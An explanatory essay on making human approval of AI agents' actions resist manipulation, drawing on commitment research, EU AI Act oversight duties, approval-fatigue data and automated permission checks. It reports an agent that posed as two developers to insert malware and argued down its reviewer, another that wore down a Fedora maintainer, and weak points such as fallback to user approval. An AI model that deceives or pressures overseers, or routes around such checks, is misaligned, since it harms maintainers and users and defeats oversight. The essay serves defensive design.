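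John's data fit this explanation. People who seemed more aware of their own present bias were less likely to open the account, but the ones who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Bad luck, such as a sudden loss of income, is a less likely cause of the defaults. Most clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed the whole plan, and random misfortunes would have caused more failures in between.

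John's results suggest that a manager who offers overseers a penalty, and takes acceptance as a sign that they will refuse, could be misled. Those who accept may include many who underestimate the temptation, while some of those who decline know themselves better.

John also collected results from other research on commitments. The table gives a selection, along with her own.

| Commitment | Cost of failing | Accepted it | Kept to it |
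|---|---|---|---|
| Make regular deposits (John) | Penalty of 150–300 pesos | 27% | 45% |
| Stop smoking (Giné and colleagues) | Loss of the deposit | 11% | 34% |
| Lose weight, in a commercial bet | $143 on average | – | 20% |
| Never go 14 days without visiting a gym | $58 on average | 12% | 63% |
| Meet a daily target for data entry | Half the day's pay | 36% | 97% |

The data-entry workers stand out. They chose cautious targets for themselves, but they did not choose the size of the penalty, which was large. This suggests that an organisation should set the penalty for an improper approval rather than leave the overseer to guess what would deter her. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ greatly and typing enough records in a day may be easier than giving up cigarettes. These workers had also volunteered for the arrangement, so their results don't show how well a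 penalty works on people who never wanted one.

The claim that precommitment does little therefore fits vows much better than hard constraints. A vow gives the overseer no new reason to keep it except the discomfort of breaking it, and six of the ten students who had agreed to tell their class a funny story backed out. If-then plans help more, at least when nobody is working against them. Penalties change behaviour on average but don't work for many of the people who choose their own. Removing the option doesn't depend on willpower, provided that the overseer can't easily restore it or get the same result another way.

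An opponent can also attack hard constraints. He might offer to make up an overseer's lost bonus, or argue that the penalty doesn't cover this approval. If she has given up the power to approve, he has to persuade whoever can restore it, and that person may be as open to pressure as she was. This is still harder than getting her to break a vow, because he needs a second person's agreement and may not get it before the deadline he has invented.

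### When refusing is the mistake

Hard constraints do harm when they block a request the overseer ought to approve. Hyndman and Bisin make a similar point about deadlines, which can do harm by preventing people from finishing a task later under better conditions. If an engineer can't grant write access at night, a manipulative agent can't persuade her to do so, but an honest agent also can't repair a fault that is corrupting customers' records.

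Whether a complete block on approvals is worth having depends on how many requests are genuine emergencies. Suppose an improper approval costs a company 10, and refusing a genuine emergency request costs it 50. Without a block, the overseer would approve every genuine request and 40% of the improper ones. If 2 of every 100 requests are genuine, the block prevents losses of 98 × 0.4 × 10 = 392 and causes losses of 2 × 50 = 100. If 10 are genuine, it prevents losses of 360 and causes losses of 500. With these figures, the block reduces total losses only if no more than 7 requests in 100 are genuine.

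If the overseer would yield to only 10% of improper requests, the block is worth having only when fewer than 2 in 100 requests are genuine. A company therefore needs a rough estimate of how often its overseers yield before it can tell whether a block will do more good than harm. Staging improper requests would give a better estimate than asking the overseers.

A penalty is more flexible. With a delayed penalty of 3, the overseer in the earlier example refuses the improper request, because the later consequences now count as 6.5 against a relief of 6. She would still approve a genuine repair that averted a loss of 50. But she would also approve a request from an agent that convinced her of a false emergency, so this flexibility makes a penalty less secure as well as less harmful. Penalizing her for a justified approval would also be unfair. In John's model, people who may have good reason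 to break a commitment are right to be wary of large penalties, even when no smaller penalty would make them keep it.

The bank in Ashraf and colleagues' study dealt with the problem by allowing a few exceptions that didn't require anyone to judge a client's story. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency with a hospital bill, for a death in the family with a death certificate, or for a move out of the area with confirmation from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. A company could likewise let an engineer override a block when its monitoring system reports an outage, as long as the agent asking for access can't write that report itself.

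## Building approval steps that do not depend on resolve

An override tied to an outage report works without relying on the engineer's resolve. An organisation can design the rest of an approval step the same way, so that a bad request tends to fail even when she is tired, embarrassed or half convinced. European law mostly focuses instead on equipping the person who decides.

### What European law requires

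The European Commission's *Article 14*, with amendments up to July 2026, sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting their output, overriding them and stopping them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them.

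These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The engineer's coding agent would probably fall outside both groups.

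The articles rely heavily on what the overseer knows and is allowed to do. Both matter, but most of the students who knew they could refuse still handed over their phones, and most readers warned about a chatbot's sponsored books still chose one. Neither article expressly requires testing whether an overseer refuses bad requests, though a regulator could argue that nobody can call oversight effective without such evidence.

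*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act naming automation bias specifically. That bias is only part of an overseer's problem, because an engineer who gives in to an impatient manager, or to an agent that begs not to be deleted, isn't automatically relying on a machine's output.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two-person rule changes the procedure so that the outcome no longer depends on one person's awareness.

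### How approving requests wears people down

Awareness is hard to keep up for hours. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Because the overseer rarely needs to intervene, she loses track of what the agent is doing, and in time she may lose the skill to do the task herself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because improving a machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails.

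Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer less careful. The paper bases this argument on related research and does not measure the effect.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they evidently don't agree to everything.

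Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

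| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran this study to support making the check its default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so engineers guarding a live database may do better. Nobody argued with the testers, and they failed mostly through inattention, which happens before resolve can matter.

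Supervising an agent can help people in some ways and hurt them in others. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are website designs that trick or push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of a web agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

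The paper reports that supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Some gains were large. When a website had ticked a harmful option in advance, 33% of people working alone avoided it, compared with 80% of supervisors. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough.

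Supervisors nevertheless noticed fewer manipulations. When asked, they said they had not seen one 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several admitted looking only at the item the agent had selected. Supervisors often avoided harm by stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't recognised a trick. That suggests instructing overseers to stop an agent whenever it departs from its plan, without first working out why. However, these supervisors were stopping a recording, so they did not have to explain a delay, as someone who stops a real agent on release day would.

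### An attack that reviewers stopped

In late July 2026, an AI agent being tested at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) posed as two developers to get malicious code into a real open-source program. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but it takes effect only if the maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer was in much the same position as the engineer.

The person who raised the alarm, Sinan Can Demir, had no authority over the program (Reuters, 2026). He was a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was contributing to open-source projects to improve his chances of an internship. He saw that the proposed change contained hidden malware and posted a public warning. Two accounts replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. He assumed they were people, and he told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone."

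According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir then ran the code in his own sandbox and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. The test confirmed the code was malicious. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons".

Demir went from sure to unsure, as people in the persuasion experiments did, but the outcome did not depend on his certainty because he then ran a test whose result no argument could change. The procedure also helped him by keeping the code out unless the maintainer acted, and the maintainer had no release to finish that night. Demir gained nothing if the program accepted the change, whereas the engineer wants the agent's fix to go through.

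AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits human review and good security practice, but calls the margin "narrow" in several cases because it depended on vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Demir happened to be looking for projects to help with that week. The incident shows that reviewers can resist a deceptive AI system, but not how often they do, since a successful attack might have gone unnoticed.

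Two months earlier, a different maintainer had given in to an agent that submitted an incorrect fix to the installer for Fedora, a version of Linux. Adam Williamson wrote on the Fedora developers' mailing list that when the maintainer objected, the agent replied with AI-written justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". It's FOSS reports that the installer's developers reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. It is unclear who was running the agent, because the account's owner responded to Williamson (2026) with a statement about his credentials.

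The account of the Fedora case is Williamson's reading of a public exchange, and the fix was wrong but not malicious. Still, Demir settled the dispute by running the code, while the Fedora maintainer seems to have tried to settle it by discussion with an opponent that could keep replying indefinitely, and that difference matters for design.

### Testing the facts without the agent's help

The engineer can run a similar check by giving the agent a copy of the customer database filled with invented records and letting it try its fix there. If the failing test then passes, the task did not need write access to the live data. This result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's explanation was, and she doesn't have to find the flaw in it.

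Such a test takes time, and somebody has to build the copy and keep it realistic. It can also be dangerous, so an overseer should run suspicious code only where it can reach nothing of value. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of an outsider who tried the code. The diagram lists this before the public warning, so the order of events differs from SC Media's account, unless there was more than one test.

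An automated check can also work without the agent's justifications. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It does not receive the agent's own messages, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the check became worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

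The check blocked only 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's ordinary work. But it missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Ignoring the agent's words also discards some accurate information, so the check can't always distinguish between a job name the agent looked up and one it made up when it is trying to cancel a job.

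Attackers can find weaknesses in an automated check too. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked a later version of the check with artificial examples, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Another weak point is the fallback to user approval. If the check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This helps an honest agent that is stuck, but it also lets a persistent agent put its requests to the user. Users caught far fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and by then the user may have been working for hours. An organisation could send these cases to somebody who has not been part of the session, along with a list of everything the check blocked.

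An overseer can copy the blind check by reading the original instruction and the requested action, and writing down her decision before she opens the agent's explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends a similar step to keep an AI's recommendation from shaping a person's judgment. If the explanation changes her mind, she will know that it did, and she can look for a fact that would justify the change.

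### Feedback on decisions

Immediate feedback helped students resist a misleading AI, but an overseer may get none for months. An organisation can provide it by planting requests it knows are improper and telling her, as soon as she decides on each one, whether she was right.

Planting improper requests also makes them more common. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is improper and an overseer handles 100 a day. She will see an improper one about every ten working days, which gives her little reason to read the others closely. If the organisation plants one in every 50, she will see about two a day.

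*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests treating missed planted requests as a signal that an overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. It also warns that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work to score well on it. An overseer might learn to recognise the planted requests, or refuse so many proper ones that her colleagues bypass her. The paper does not test the idea on people supervising agents. The fall in testers' refusals from 17% to 5% suggests when a break might help, but Anthropic did not test whether a break would restore their attention.

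### A second reviewer outside the conversation

Demir was, in effect, a second reviewer. A company can make a second review routine by requiring two people to approve any serious request. The second review helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly approves 30% of improper requests. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. But two people who share a deadline, a manager and the agent's misleading explanation will often be wrong about the same requests. If p is each reviewer's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors, then

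chance that both wrongly approve = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With r at 0.5, the chance that both reviewers wrongly approve a request is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%. The second reviewer then catches 35% of the first reviewer's wrong approvals, while an independent one would catch 70%.

Adding a second reviewer can even make approval less safe if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Suppose that sharing the work raises each person's error rate from 30% to 45%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both wrongly approve about 33% of improper requests, compared with 30% for one reviewer alone. These figures are invented, but they show why a company can't assume that two approvals are safer than one.

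In Anthropic's study, the human testers and the automated check made related errors. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, but they refused only six. Commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to spot as well. Adding an inattentive person to the check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

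The second reviewer should see the request and the test results, but not the agent's arguments or the first reviewer's decision, so that she is less likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. She should not be waiting for the same release, and ideally she should report to a different manager. The Act similarly requires two people to verify a biometric match separately. The company also has to confirm who she is, because in the AISI case the second developer who vouched for the code was the agent itself. If the second reviewer is another AI model, it may not be independent. Demir got useful help from a chatbot made by the same company as the model behind the attack, but models with similar training may share blind spots.

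Requiring two reviewers to approve each request takes more staff time and blocks more legitimate work. If each reviewer independently turns down 5% of proper requests, the pair turns down nearly 10%. A company would therefore want to reserve double review for approvals that could do serious or permanent harm.

### Delay

A compulsory wait gives strong feelings time to fade and other people time to notice a problem. In the AISI case, the technical report's timeline covers about 34.5 hours. If the maintainer had accepted the code within minutes, Demir's warning would have come too late to keep it out.

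No experiment described so far has tested a compulsory wait before approving an AI system's actions, so the case for it is indirect. People with 30 seconds to decide rarely recovered from an AI's wrong advice, but that is stronger evidence against very short deadlines than for long waits. Even a long wait would not help an overseer who spends it talking to the agent. She should close the conversation and use the time to run a test or get a second opinion.

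Waiting does harm when an emergency is real, but it may do less than an agent's request suggests, because the agent can often do something else in the meantime. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. A company could also allow steps it can undo, such as switching the database to read-only, while making those it can't undo wait for approval.

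### Rules that leave no room for argument

A company may decide that no explanation should be enough to get certain actions approved. Claude Code's automated check has a category of these, called hard denies, which it is meant never to approve. One is sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own rules. The agent gains nothing by arguing, because the rules apply whatever the reasons for the action.

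Good approval rules depend on facts a computer can check, unlike a ban on unnecessary access. Before an agent uploads code, for instance, a program checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

A user can still carry out a forbidden action by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. This lets her act in cases nobody foresaw, but it also means an adversary can ask her to bypass the rules. The earlier arithmetic for hard precommitment also applies to these rules.

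People may respond to too many restrictions by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. If an organisation blocks every slightly risky action, its engineers may turn off all the warnings. A few rules that cover the worst outcomes and that individual engineers can't switch off would probably protect it better.

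### What phishing drills show about training

Companies often try to improve the person instead. The largest body of experience comes from phishing drills, in which an employer sends staff fake emails designed to get them to click a link or give away a password. Employees who fall for one usually see a short lesson. As in an attack on an approval prompt, someone uses deception to get a person to do something with one click that she knows she shouldn't.

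In a trial published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, and randomly assigned them to different kinds of anti-phishing training or to none. Trained employees failed these tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. By the end, more than half of the staff had clicked on at least one link.

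This is partly because most people spent a minute or less on the lessons. A longer or more active course might do better, as the LLMimic tutorial did against AI persuasion, at least immediately afterwards. But in an earlier 15-month trial at a large company, Daniele Lain and colleagues found that such lessons could make employees more likely to fall for later emails.

In the UC San Diego study, click rates also varied widely with the content of the email. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, compared with about 31% for a message about changes to the holiday policy. An organisation that tested its staff only with the password email would have concluded that they were very hard to fool.

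The trial gives little reason to think that a yearly course on manipulation, or a short lesson after each mistake, would make an overseer's assurance much more reliable. The comparison is imperfect, because clicking a link in a busy inbox differs from approving a database request, and refusing requests is not the main job of hospital staff. The drills were more useful as a measurement, because the hospital learned from them how often its staff clicked and on which messages.

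### Choosing overseers by what they do

An organisation could use the same kind of measurement to choose its overseers, by staging improper requests with the pressure a real adversary might apply and recording who refuses. In the voting records, people's past conduct predicted their behaviour better than their own forecasts did, so observed refusals should be more informative than promises. But no study described here has checked whether overseers who refuse staged requests also refuse real ones.

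Staged requests provide limited evidence about an individual overseer. An overseer who refuses all 20 requests in a test might still yield 14% of the time, since someone with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. Supporting her claim of a 99% refusal rate with the same confidence would require about 300 refusals in a row. Few employers would stage that many requests, and she would learn to recognise them long before the end.

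A team's average failure rate is easier to estimate than any one overseer's. If 30 overseers each face ten staged requests, the organisation has 300 decisions from which to estimate how often its approval step fails. It can then decide whether to add a second reviewer or a fixed rule, even if it can't tell which overseer is most likely to give way. A few tests may still identify someone who approves nearly everything.

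The difficulty of the test matters as much as its length, as the two phishing emails show. Overseers who refuse a crude request may approve one that arrives at the end of a long shift with a colleague's name on it. Realistic tests also involve deceiving employees and putting them under stress. Employees who expect to be punished for failing have a reason to hide their real mistakes. The organisation should at least tell overseers that it runs such tests, even if it doesn't tell them when.

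### What is left for a person to decide

A critic could object that this defeats the purpose of having a person. Companies put people in approval steps because rules can't cover every case. If a rule determines the decision, a machine checks the facts, and the overseer isn't allowed to listen to the agent's reasons, she seems to contribute only a signature.

The objection is right about some approval steps. If an overseer approves 97% of prompts and misses most of the dangerous ones, her presence mainly gives other people false confidence, and they may blame her when something goes wrong. An organisation would do better to automate those decisions openly, as Anthropic has done for many of its users, and take responsibility for the result.

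A rule can limit an engineer's power to approve requests without limiting her power to refuse them. If the rule bans write access to live customer data, she can't grant that access, however persuasive the request. She can still refuse a request that the rules allow if something about it seems wrong. An adversary could exploit this discretion to refuse only if he wanted something refused, such as a security update, and the company would need a separate safeguard against that.

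No rule told Demir to examine a stranger's code. He noticed something odd, and a list of forbidden actions can't replace that kind of human contribution. The measures above would have protected his judgment when it was weakest, after two apparent colleagues had told him he was wrong.

People also have to write the rules, decide which exceptions to allow and change both when they turn out badly. They can do this calmly, with colleagues and with no agent waiting for an answer. They still use discretion, but earlier and under conditions that are harder for an adversary to control. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its automated check running.

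Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that plan review is one place to direct that attention. The figure shows that they read plans closely enough to object to them, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers at that stage, since they may reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. The engineer could spend 20 minutes in the morning reviewing the agent's plan to fix the failing test and strike out any step that touches customer records. If the agent requested write access to the live database that afternoon, the system would refuse without asking her.
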